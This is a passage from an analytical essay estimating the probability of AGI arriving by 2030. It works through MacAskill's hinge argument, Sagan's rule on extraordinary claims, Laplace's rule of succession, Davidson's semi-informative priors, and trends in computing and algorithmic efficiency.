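MacAskill's upper figure for the probability that our century is the most influential is 1%. On that figure, if AGI would give our century an even chance of being the most influential, the probability of AGI this century can't exceed 2%. If AGI would give it only a 1 in 10 chance, the limit is 10%. The limit therefore depends on how AGI would affect the world, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

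MacAskill later published a version of the argument in which we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen 2023) criticised this version, along with ambiguities in the definition of influence. We know that we are not a typical sample in one respect. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we are among the very first people, as Holden Karnofsky (2021) points out in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thinks it reasonable to expect people to launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries. That gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for the launch. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his estimate for this century, and that evidence has to make up the difference.

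He also proposes a good test for such arguments. Presumably somebody, at some time, will live in the most important century, and we should distrust any reasoning that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't. The same test applies to AGI. If AGI ever arrives, someone reasoning from the even spread over a million centuries would have dismissed the idea that it was near just as readily in the decade before as in the Middle Ages.

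### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the rule behind the best-known argument for dismissal in 1979:

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
2. AGI this decade is an extraordinary claim.
3. The evidence for it is not extraordinary.
4. So nobody should take it seriously.

In *Epistemics*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) includes ambitious expectations about AI among the claims that need such evidence. He adds that it isn't enough to show that a claim is physically possible, or that a few considerations favour it. In another paper, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he uses the rule against the singularity hypothesis, on which AI would take a few years at most to become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human. That is a much stronger claim than AGI.

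The first premise restates Bayes' rule, under which a lower prior requires a higher likelihood ratio. Everyone in this dispute can accept it, but Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the premise to David Hume's essay on miracles, where an extraordinary claim is one that a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts. A claim doesn't qualify merely because it is new or because most people reject it. A man walking on water would contradict everything we have observed about people and water. No comparable evidence rules out AGI by 2030, since brains already do all the tasks in question and no known law of nature prevents a machine from doing them.

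But Hume's definition leaves out many claims that contradict no law of nature and still deserve a tiny probability, such as the claim that a particular ticket will win next week's lottery. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, an entry on a website about reasoning and AI, also counts claims with unsupported complexity or precise detail as extraordinary. By this standard, "AGI by 2030" is more extraordinary than "AGI eventually" because it adds a date. How much more extraordinary depends on how many other dates are plausible, which again depends on the choice of range.

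Arbital also lists features that don't make a claim extraordinary, including important consequences and dubious motives for believing it. A stranger who offers to rent you a flat in New York may be lying, but owning a flat there is ordinary. The motive to lie makes the offer weaker evidence but doesn't change the prior. The commenter in the forum thread argued that AI companies will always say AGI is close, whatever they believe, because they could go bankrupt if investors lost faith. That is a good reason to discount what their chief executives say, but it doesn't make AGI less likely.

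The same entry recommends trusting deep regularities over superficial ones. Before anyone had looked at the temperature record, the physics of carbon dioxide was a better guide to global warming than the fact that some country's average summer temperature had never exceeded 30°C. The fact that no machine has ever matched experts at everything resembles the fact about summers, since it would stay true until the first such machine was built. But nobody has a theory of intelligence as solid as the physics of carbon dioxide, so people who expect AGI soon can't derive a date from one either.

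### Burden of proof and the number of believers

Some sceptics add that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim. Häggström (2017) attributes this view to Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, two critics of the idea that superintelligent AI is within human reach. Karl Popper observed that a single non-white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are white. By analogy, Lappin and Dubhashi held that people should accept that superintelligence is out of reach until somebody builds it, and they dismissed all indirect evidence. Häggström answers that neither hypothesis is obviously more plausible at the outset, so both should face the same standard.

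A burden of proof is useful in court, where one side must win even if the evidence is inconclusive, but a forecast doesn't have to end in a verdict. The probability that AGI arrives this decade and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other, and "below 1 in 1,000" needs as much support as any other number. Karnofsky uses "burden of proof" in a milder sense. He thinks that when a claim sounds too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For example, a founder who predicts that her startup will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from the many others that hoped to be. This gives a starting probability, which evidence can then change.

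Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to make the future qualitatively different, and he focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the work of speeding up science and technology. He concluded that forecasts of such AI do not face an enormous burden of proof, but he was mainly defending forecasts for the whole century. He gave more than a 10% chance by 2036, and said that the economy's slow growth made him particularly sceptical of dates that early. That reservation also applies to forecasts of AGI by 2030.

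If AGI this decade is not extraordinary in Hume's sense, the opinions of serious people might be enough to justify giving it at least a 1% chance. One participant in the forum thread argued roughly this, citing AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Another objected that about 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including far more professors and scientists than believe in near-term AGI, and asked whether we should therefore give more than a 1% chance to Hinduism being correct about metaphysics, consciousness and morality.

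The objection works against an argument that only counts believers. A widely held belief is evidence only to the extent that people would be more likely to hold it if it were true than if it were false. Most Hindus were born into Hindu families and would probably hold the same beliefs either way, so their number is very weak evidence. Climate scientists' agreement on global warming is very strong evidence, because they would probably not have agreed if the measurements had gone against it. AI researchers' opinion about AGI is somewhere in between. They know the technology, but AGI has never arrived, so nobody has been able to check their judgement about it. Their opinion deserves some weight, and how much depends on their record as forecasters.

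The participant who cited Hinton and Bengio also pointed to investors, who rarely put large sums into a 1 in 1,000 chance. The sceptic answered that investors often don't understand what they are buying, and gave the example of Lovable, a Swedish startup valued at $6.6 billion although its only product runs on other companies' language models. A simpler answer is that investors can make money from AI that falls well short of AGI.

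### How confident is 1 in 1,000?

Someone who puts AGI this decade at 1 in 1,000 should be willing to risk $900 to win $1 by betting against it. If she makes a thousand independent claims with the same confidence, she should expect about one to be wrong. She also has to be very sure of her own reasoning. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving this decade if her reasoning is mistaken. Then she can't put the chance of a mistake above 2%, because 2% of 5% is 1 in 1,000.

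Confident dismissals of a technology have sometimes been proved wrong within a decade. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor nine years later.

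These stories are famous because the experts were wrong. Anyone who said in 1960, 1980 or 2000 that fusion would not supply commercial electricity within ten years was right, but correct denials like these are rarely retold. Without a fair sample of confident denials, we can't say how often they turn out to be wrong. MacAskill had the same sampling problem when he listed technologies that people had feared too much, including trains and bicycles. He called his examples anecdotes and wished that somebody would investigate properly.

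Even a perfect record would have to be very long to show a very low error rate. If a forecaster has made a hundred independent denials and all of them were right, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that her error rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 correct denials in a row. Nor will the end of the decade settle the matter. If 2030 passes without AGI, someone who put the chance at 1 in 50,000 and someone who put it at 2% can both claim to have been right, and the outcome favours the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.02.

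Thorstad responds that tiny probabilities are normal. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) he imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, which he would give a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. There are countless strong claims about the distant future, and most exclude one another, so most must be extremely improbable. He therefore thinks the default probability for such a claim is close to zero, and that anyone who assigns it 1% needs an argument for that figure. Thorstad was criticising a passage by Yetter-Chappell, who replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and that endless carols are far less credible than the scenario they were debating.

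Thorstad is right that assigning even a 1% probability needs justification. But his argument works best on claims with many independent parts. His main target was the hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is very high now, will fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. AGI by 2030 requires meeting a demanding threshold by a set date, but it doesn't require a long series of further events. The alternatives are AGI at other times and no AGI at all. We can assign a lottery ticket a tiny probability of winning because we know how many tickets there are, but people disagree about the equivalent number for AGI.

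### How low a prior can go without data

Abstract arguments can rule out confidence that AGI will arrive this decade. The highest figure in the table above is about 5%, and it requires a cut-off of only 1,000 years. Reaching 10% requires some knowledge of technology or AI.

It is much harder to justify dismissing AGI this decade from these priors. Suppose someone accepts a cut-off of 10,000 years and can't decide between the even spread and the equal chance per order of magnitude. Averaging the two gives her a probability of about 1.5% for the years from 2021 to 2030. By December 2026, six of those years have passed without AGI, and her probability for the remaining four is about 0.6%. To raise that to 10%, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19, which is equivalent to between four and five independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds.

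To keep her probability for those four years below 1 in 1,000 with the same cut-off, she would have to be about 94% sure that the even spread is the right prior.

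## What probability follows from the years of failure so far?

People have been trying to build AGI since 1956, so far without success. To find out what follows from that alone, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly update on how much effort goes into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. She has never heard of chess programs or language models, so her probability can serve as a prior for anyone who wants to treat those systems as evidence. She does know that AGI is the goal of a serious research field, so she has more information than someone who merely spreads the probability over centuries.

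### Laplace's rule of succession

Dividing successes by attempts would give AGI a probability of zero. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's framework, points out that this can't be right, because it would rule out everything nobody has invented yet.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better method when he asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if you have seen it rise every day so far and know nothing else about the universe. He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. For AGI, each year of research becomes a trial with the same unknown chance p of success.

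The answer doesn't require calculus. Pick p at random between 0 and 1. Then pick another random number for each year, and count the year as a success if its number is below p. All of the first n years fail only if p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Any of them is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of this is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance that n + m years all fail is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance for n + m years by the chance for n years gives the chance that the next m years fail too, once the first n have failed. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that AGI arrives in the next m years:

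m / (n + m + 1)

For a single year this is 1/(n + 2), the usual form of the rule. It is as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before research began, and then added the real failures.

Davidson counted 64 years of failure by the end of 2020 and looked 16 years ahead, to the end of 2036. The rule gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI is developed in that period.

### Why 20% is too high

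Davidson rejects this result. With no failures yet, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Someone who starts out so optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures, because those failures are her only reason for doubt. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, which ignores the fact that most buildings last much longer.

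The rule's early predictions also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance however short it is. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first ten years falls from 91% to 83%. If it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%. After many failures the length hardly matters, and monthly trials still give 20% for 2021 to 2036. That 20% is too high because of the rule's initial optimism, but the dependence on trial length suggests that the 50% wasn't based on anything about AGI.

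### Davidson's repair

Davidson replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster must choose. The most important is the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first trial would succeed, as judged before any research. The others are the date when trials begin, the definition of a trial, and the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast the forecaster lowers her estimate as failures accumulate.

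The formula is simplest with one virtual success, Davidson's usual choice. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N. Instead of picking one random number for p, pick N − 1 of them and let p be the smallest. The first year succeeds only if its own number is smaller than all of these, which has a chance of 1/N. The first n years all fail if the smallest of all N − 1 + n numbers is one of the original N − 1, which has a chance of (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). The same division as before gives the chance of AGI in the next m trials after n failures:

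m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, and the formula gives 16/81, or about 20%, for Davidson's example. His own central value for 1/N is 1/300, which gives 16/379, or 4.2%, for the same 16 years.

N − 1 is also the number of trials within which the forecaster, at the outset, thought success as likely as not. With one trial per year, a first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means a 50% chance that AGI takes less than about 300 years, and a 25% chance that it takes less than 100. Setting the median in calendar time removes the problem with the length of a trial. Someone who would have given AGI a 10% chance in the first 20 years has a median of 180 years, or 2,160 months, and she gets the same forecasts whichever unit she uses.

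If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then with v virtual successes the chance for the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). If a forecaster starts at 1/100 and sees 50 years of failure, one virtual success lowers her yearly chance to 1/150. A tenth of a virtual success lowers it to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is far too much, since 50 failures are not very surprising if the chance was 1/100. Ten lower it only to 1/105, which would make sense if she had learned quite precisely how hard AGI was from many similar projects. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. The choice has little effect when the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with 0.5 virtual successes, 4.2% with one and 5.1% with ten.

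The start date matters less than one might expect. Davidson uses 1956 but also tries 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thinks the brain has. This raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. A sceptic could argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since society began. That lowers the estimate to 0.22%, but only if ancient years count as much as modern ones. When Davidson weighted the early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate for 2036 was about 3%.

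Davidson defined trials in three ways, by calendar years, by growth in research effort and by growth in computing. Combining all three gave him an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. With calendar years alone, his range was about 1% to 10%.

### The chance for 2027 to 2030

Davidson's own results stop at the end of 2020, so the last two columns of this table update them by putting later dates into his formula, with one virtual success. Counting every calendar year from 1956 to 2026 gives 71 failures and leaves four years of the decade. Davidson's way of counting would give 70 failures, but the rounded results are the same.

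| First-trial probability | 2021 to 2036 | 2021 to 2030 | 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 13% | 5.3% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Calendar time alone does not give a substantial probability of AGI this decade. With a start in 1956 and one virtual success, the probability for 2027 to 2030 is at most 5.3%, however high the first-trial probability. A later start raises the probability only a little. With a start in 2000 and a first-trial probability of 1/50, the highest Davidson considers defensible, it is 5%. Laplace's rule with a start in 2000 gives more than 10%, but it also implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving in the first year.

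Most of the drop between the last two columns comes from having fewer years left. At 1/300, the chance for a single year was 1/364 in 2021 and will be 1/371 in 2027, so six more failures hardly change it.

These probabilities are low, but evidence could still raise them to 10%. Starting from 1.1%, this takes a likelihood ratio of about 10, or between three and four independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds. The required ratio is about 5 for someone who chose 1/100 and about 30 for someone who chose 1/1,000.

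### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The result therefore depends mainly on N, and nobody can measure N. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes.

Davidson thinks the most relevant class is the ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Taken at face value, that median would give a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 2.7% chance for 2027 to 2030. But a list of completed projects leaves out the goals that scientists never reached, and AGI may be harder than most. To allow for this, Davidson's conservative estimate is a 25% chance of success in the field's first 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is 50% in the first 50 years, or about 1/50. He also argues that nobody should have put the chance for the first 100 years below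 about 3%, so the lowest first-trial probability he accepts is 1/3,000.

A second class consists of technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes that there have been two so far, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Since the next one might not be AGI, the chance of AGI is lower than the chance of any such technology, and he gets an upper limit of 1/130. This is a useful way to quantify the common feeling that AGI would change too much to be realistic. He calls the class only somewhat informative, because perhaps no past technology had as large an effect as AGI would.

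The third class is a check that the method doesn't predict too much. Scientists are working on other ambitious technologies besides AGI, and if each had a high chance of success, we should expect many of them to arrive. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If the expected number arriving in ten years is below 0.5, the first-trial probability should be below 1/100, and if the expected number is below 0.25, it should be below 1/300. When a reader suggested that the same prior should apply to mind reading and to medicine that keeps extending people's lives faster than they age, Davidson agreed that the framework could cover other technologies. He trusts the exact limits very little, partly because it is hard to say which technologies belong on the list.

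His last class is notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least informative because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. One of his reviewers, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, gave it more weight because he thought it could indicate how often breakthroughs happen, though that depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough.

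Davidson considers all of these arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and thinks someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Varying 1/300 by a factor of three in each direction gives a probability between 0.4% and 2.3% for 2027 to 2030. According to Epoch AI, the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions, and the table above supports this.

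Choosing a first-trial probability today also risks counting the failures twice. The probability should be what someone could reasonably have believed in 1956, but anyone choosing it now knows that AGI has taken longer than the founders of the field hoped. Davidson accepts that this knowledge may have made his range too low, and that the Dartmouth researchers' optimism is some reason for a higher value, though not one near 50%.

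### How much do the failures show?

Davidson found that 70 years of failed attempts to build AGI only weakly support the conclusion that people are very unlikely to succeed soon.

Seventy-one years of failure barely help to decide between moderate and extreme doubt about AGI, because anyone who expected AGI to be hard also expected these failures. A forecaster who began with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 gave a 93% chance to there being no AGI by the end of 2026. One who began with 1/100 gave it 58%, so the likelihood ratio between their views is only 1.6. The failures are much stronger evidence against a very optimistic prior such as Laplace's rule, which gave only a 1.4% chance of getting this far without AGI.

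A forecaster who starts with a probability of 1/1,000 ends up at 1/1,071 for 2027, while one who starts at 1/2 ends up at 1/73. The first forecaster was therefore nearly as sceptical before the research began.

Davidson concludes that a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from a low first-trial probability, which means believing that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. For the formula to give less than 1 in 1,000 for 2027 to 2030, N − 1 has to exceed 3,925. A forecaster in 1956 would have needed to think that AGI was as likely as not to take more than 3,900 years of work, and to give it about a 2.5% chance of arriving in the first century. That is a little below the lowest value Davidson accepts. It may be defensible, but it needs an argument beyond the failures so far for why AGI is so hard.

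A sceptic could also say that the failures suggest AGI is impossible. Davidson tested this by giving impossibility a 20% chance at the outset. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise that chance to only 23%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. With 1/10, the failures raise the chance of impossibility to 67%, because a forecaster who thought AGI would be easy if it were possible has to take its absence as a sign that it isn't. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, which is less than the 7.9% that comes from 1/50.

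### Objections to treating research as repeated trials

The framework treats each year like the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The estimated chance in Davidson's formula is highest in the first year and falls after every failure, which makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in 1970. This is unrealistic, as Davidson agrees, because research builds on earlier work and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Someone who thinks success was impossible for the first ten years can start counting in 1966 instead. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this raises the probability of AGI in 2027 to 2030 only from 1.07% to 1.10%. Davidson also tried models in which AGI takes several steps, and after a few decades their yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple version's.

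He also replies, more generally, that the coin tosses aren't necessary. They are one way to produce a curve showing how much probability each year gets, and a forecaster could draw that curve directly. If she keeps the same view of how hard AGI is, changing the curve's shape doesn't move much probability into or out of any particular 16 years. For example, a constant chance of 1/300 a year gives 5.2% by 2036 instead of 4.2%. He thinks other reasonable curves would change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this isn't conclusive. His curves also can't represent a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070, but the person who went into isolation in 1956 would have no reason to single out those years.

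Davidson estimates the first-trial probability by working backwards from longer periods. He asks how likely a field like AI is to reach its goal in 50 or 100 years, then finds the value of N that fits. Some critics object that no experiment in 1956 could have produced AGI even if it had gone well, so it seems meaningless to ask for its chance of success or to derive later chances from it. This would be a serious problem if Davidson had based his estimate on that year. The term "first trial" is unfortunate, but the formula requires only a meaningful belief such as "I would have expected this to take about 300 years."

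Halpern, the reviewer with the higher opinion of the mathematical conjectures, called the study the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, and thought its central estimate as reasonable as any other. But he wouldn't bet money on it. He suspected that ten clever people would think of factors Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research or a country attacking a rival that was close to success. He also disliked using a single probability, because it hides the difference between a coin we know to be fair and a coin we know nothing about. Both get 50%, but we should change our minds much more readily about the unknown coin. He preferred to keep several probabilities, each with a weight, and to choose actions that limit how much we might regret them.

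Davidson replied with an example. Suppose that investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, and that not investing is worth 1 in either case. Four out of five equally plausible views put AGI far away. On average, investing is worth 0.6, so someone who goes by the average doesn't invest. If she wants to limit her worst regret, she invests, because she could lose 2 by not investing and only 1 by investing. Davidson thought the approach of limiting regret deserved further work but went beyond what he had set out to do. It would also leave the probability itself unchanged.

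The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who also reviewed the study, thought its numbers were too precise. Davidson considers only the first digit meaningful, so the 1.1% in the table is best read as "about 1%". The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that make readers search for them. In Davidson's framework, the assumption most worth examining is the first-trial probability.

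For many people the most important objection is that the framework ignores how close AI is to the goal. If we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, counting its failed years is a poor way to forecast it. The number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades, and nobody would have forecast it by counting failed years. Davidson agrees, and says that people who trust such measurements should rely less on his results. He deliberately left them out so that people could share a starting point before arguing about how close AI had come.

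Davidson's figures for the near future were probably too high when he published them, because his formula gave the next year or two as much probability as later years. In 2021 it was already fairly clear that AI systems would not match people at everything that soon. He suggested that anyone who could rule out AGI for some years should count them as failures in advance. Doing this for 2021 to 2025 lowered his combined estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Similarly, someone who is now sure that AGI won't arrive before 2029 has only two years of the decade left, and at 1/300 her probability falls from 1.1% to 0.5%. But she needs evidence about today's AI systems to be that sure, and the same evidence might persuade someone else to raise the figure.

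## Does fast growth in computing and research raise the probability for this decade?

Davidson's calendar-year calculation counts 1960 and 2026 equally, although far more people now work on AI and each of them has far more computing power. If success depends on how much work people have done rather than on the date, a period of fast growth should get more of the probability than its length alone would give it. Suppose the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 11% a year, which is much slower than computing has grown. The total would double in less than seven years, so researchers would do about as much in the next seven years as in all the decades since 1956.

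The main argument for a higher starting probability is that computing and research are growing fast. It requires an estimate of how much research or computing AGI needs, but no opinion about how capable today's AI systems are.

### Counting research instead of years

In Davidson's framework, a trial can also be a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He uses a percentage because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the research required, and because ideas tend to get harder to find. He starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones:

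rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If φ is below 1, as the history of research suggests, a field needs more and more researchers to keep its technology growing at a steady percentage rate. If each 1% improvement in the technology is as likely as any other to produce AGI, then each 1% increase in total research is also as likely as any other to produce it.

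Davidson sets the chance per trial by assuming that his calendar-year figures would be right for a field of typical growth. He takes 4.3% a year as typical, the rate at which the effective number of researchers in the United States grew from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades, so one year of AI research contains as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field. In the formula for calendar years, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 then count as 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, instead of 4.2%.

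The probability rises by less than the full factor of two and a half because faster growth also adds failures. Estimates of AI's growth ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which gives probabilities from 3% to 11%. The same method gives a probability of about 2% for 2027 to 2030, compared with 1.1% using calendar years.

### Computing, the brain and evolution

Davidson's other measure is the largest amount of computing that anyone has used to develop a single AI system, and a trial is a 1% increase in it. A tenfold increase therefore contains about 231 trials. By his estimate, this amount grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. With one virtual success, his formula can be written in orders of magnitude:

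m / (M + n + m)

At the outset, the forecaster thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive within M orders of magnitude of growth in computing. The computing used has since grown by n orders of magnitude without producing AGI, and it will grow by m more.

One way to choose M is to compare computing with research. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in the same period, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing.

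He also borrows from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, who estimated how much computing AGI might need by comparing it with biological processes. She called these comparisons anchors. The lifetime anchor treats training an AI as similar to raising a person. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it does about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. The evolution anchor is the computing done by all the nervous systems in the history of animal life, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations, or 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor.

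Davidson used both comparisons to set M, though he did not literally believe either. For the lifetime anchor, he started in 1956 and assumed an even chance of AGI by 10²⁴ operations. For the evolution anchor, he assumed an even chance by 10⁴¹ operations and no chance before 10²¹, which is roughly what a brain does in two weeks. Another model spreads 80% of the probability evenly between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations on a logarithmic scale and leaves 20% for more than 10⁴¹. He then calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run that year costs $100 million or $100 billion.

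| How he chose the requirement | $100 million run | $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research | 7% | 13% |
| Human lifetime | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread up to evolution | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

His central estimate is 15%. Surprisingly, the evolution anchor gives a higher probability than the lifetime anchor, even though it requires vastly more computing. The lifetime anchor implied an even chance of success by about 2020, so the absence of AGI is strong evidence against it. Someone who starts counting at 10²¹ operations has seen failure over only two and a half orders of magnitude. Later starts generally raise the estimates from these methods. With a high first-trial probability and a start in 2000, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 25% for research and 28% for computing.

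A commenter on the forum LessWrong has used the lifetime anchor to argue that AGI could arrive soon even if language models stall. The commenter estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, the same as GPT-3's training. That run cost about $4.6 million in 2020. By the time of the exchange the price had fallen to around $200,000, and the commenter expected it to be about $30,000 five years later. The argument is about thousands of researchers being able to afford to try different methods at this scale, along with much larger runs of the methods that work, rather than about a single run like the one in 2020, which did not produce AGI. The commenter put the probability of AGI within ten years at around 20% if current progress stalls, which is about 8% over four years if spread evenly.

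The sceptic in the exchange asked why the computing requirement should be near one lifetime's total rather than evolution's. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping how a newborn brain learns, and it drew on far more data than one person sees. The commenter gave this less weight because evolution seems extremely inefficient. Natural selection wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and most of the nervous systems counted in evolution's total belonged to creatures like worms and insects. But the sceptic's point holds even if engineers can skip most of that waste, because a billionth of evolution's computing is still 10³² operations, 100 million times the lifetime figure. By the end, the two nearly agreed that both possibilities deserve weight.

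### Davidson's combined estimate

Davidson combined his approaches by giving a weight of 30% each to calendar years, research and computing, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He also put some weight on a late start. He then reduced the weight of each approach according to how much probability it had given to AGI by 2020, and got his 8% probability of AGI by 2036.

His low estimate of 1% uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, gives no weight to computing, and assumes a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate of 18% uses 1/100, puts most of the weight on research and computing, and assumes a late start and a $100 billion training run. As he says, these weights rest on intuition. Someone who trusts only the computing trials should use about 15% instead of 8%.

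### How fast are the inputs growing now?

Updating these estimates to the end of 2026 requires knowing how fast computing has grown. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that the computing used in leading training runs grew more than fourfold a year. But in December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

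Estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, range from about 0.8 to 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A model that used 10²⁶ four years later used 2.5 to 12 times as much, which is growth of only 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year. This compares models from two different companies, however, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10²⁶. Growth may therefore be close to fourfold a year for the largest models, but the best-documented recent models suggest slower growth.

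Assuming a present maximum of 10²⁶ operations, the four methods in the table give probabilities between 5% and 12% for 2027 to 2030 if computing grows fourfold a year, with an average of 8%. If it grows by 50% a year, they give between 1% and 4%, with an average of about 2%. Davidson's combination, with his central weights, then gives roughly 3% for fast growth and a little under 2% for slow growth. Calendar years alone gave 1.1%, so by his method the growth in research and computing raises the probability by a factor of two or three at most.

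But his computing trials count only physical operations. If algorithms have driven most of the progress, they leave out the larger part of it.

### Adding better algorithms

An algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the operations has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Hernandez and Brown observed that the gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and people call the product effective compute. The yearly gain from algorithms is harder to measure than the number of chips.

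*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests, to estimate how much models improve for reasons other than extra computing. Within families of Llama models, which Meta trained in several sizes with the same methods, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing added about 0.168 points. The best models gained about 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra computing explained. To get the same gain from computing alone, a developer would need about six times as much computing, or e^(0.297/0.168).

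The central estimate is therefore sixfold a year, but it depends heavily on the Llama families. Ho and colleagues had only three families of four models each, and the estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. Their central estimate was ninefold for the models with the best algorithms, rather than those with the highest capability.

Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the gain in efficiency at threefold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and text collections publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of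 10²⁶, and did not include the reinforcement learning that companies now apply after the initial training. They therefore probably underestimate the gains in the largest models.

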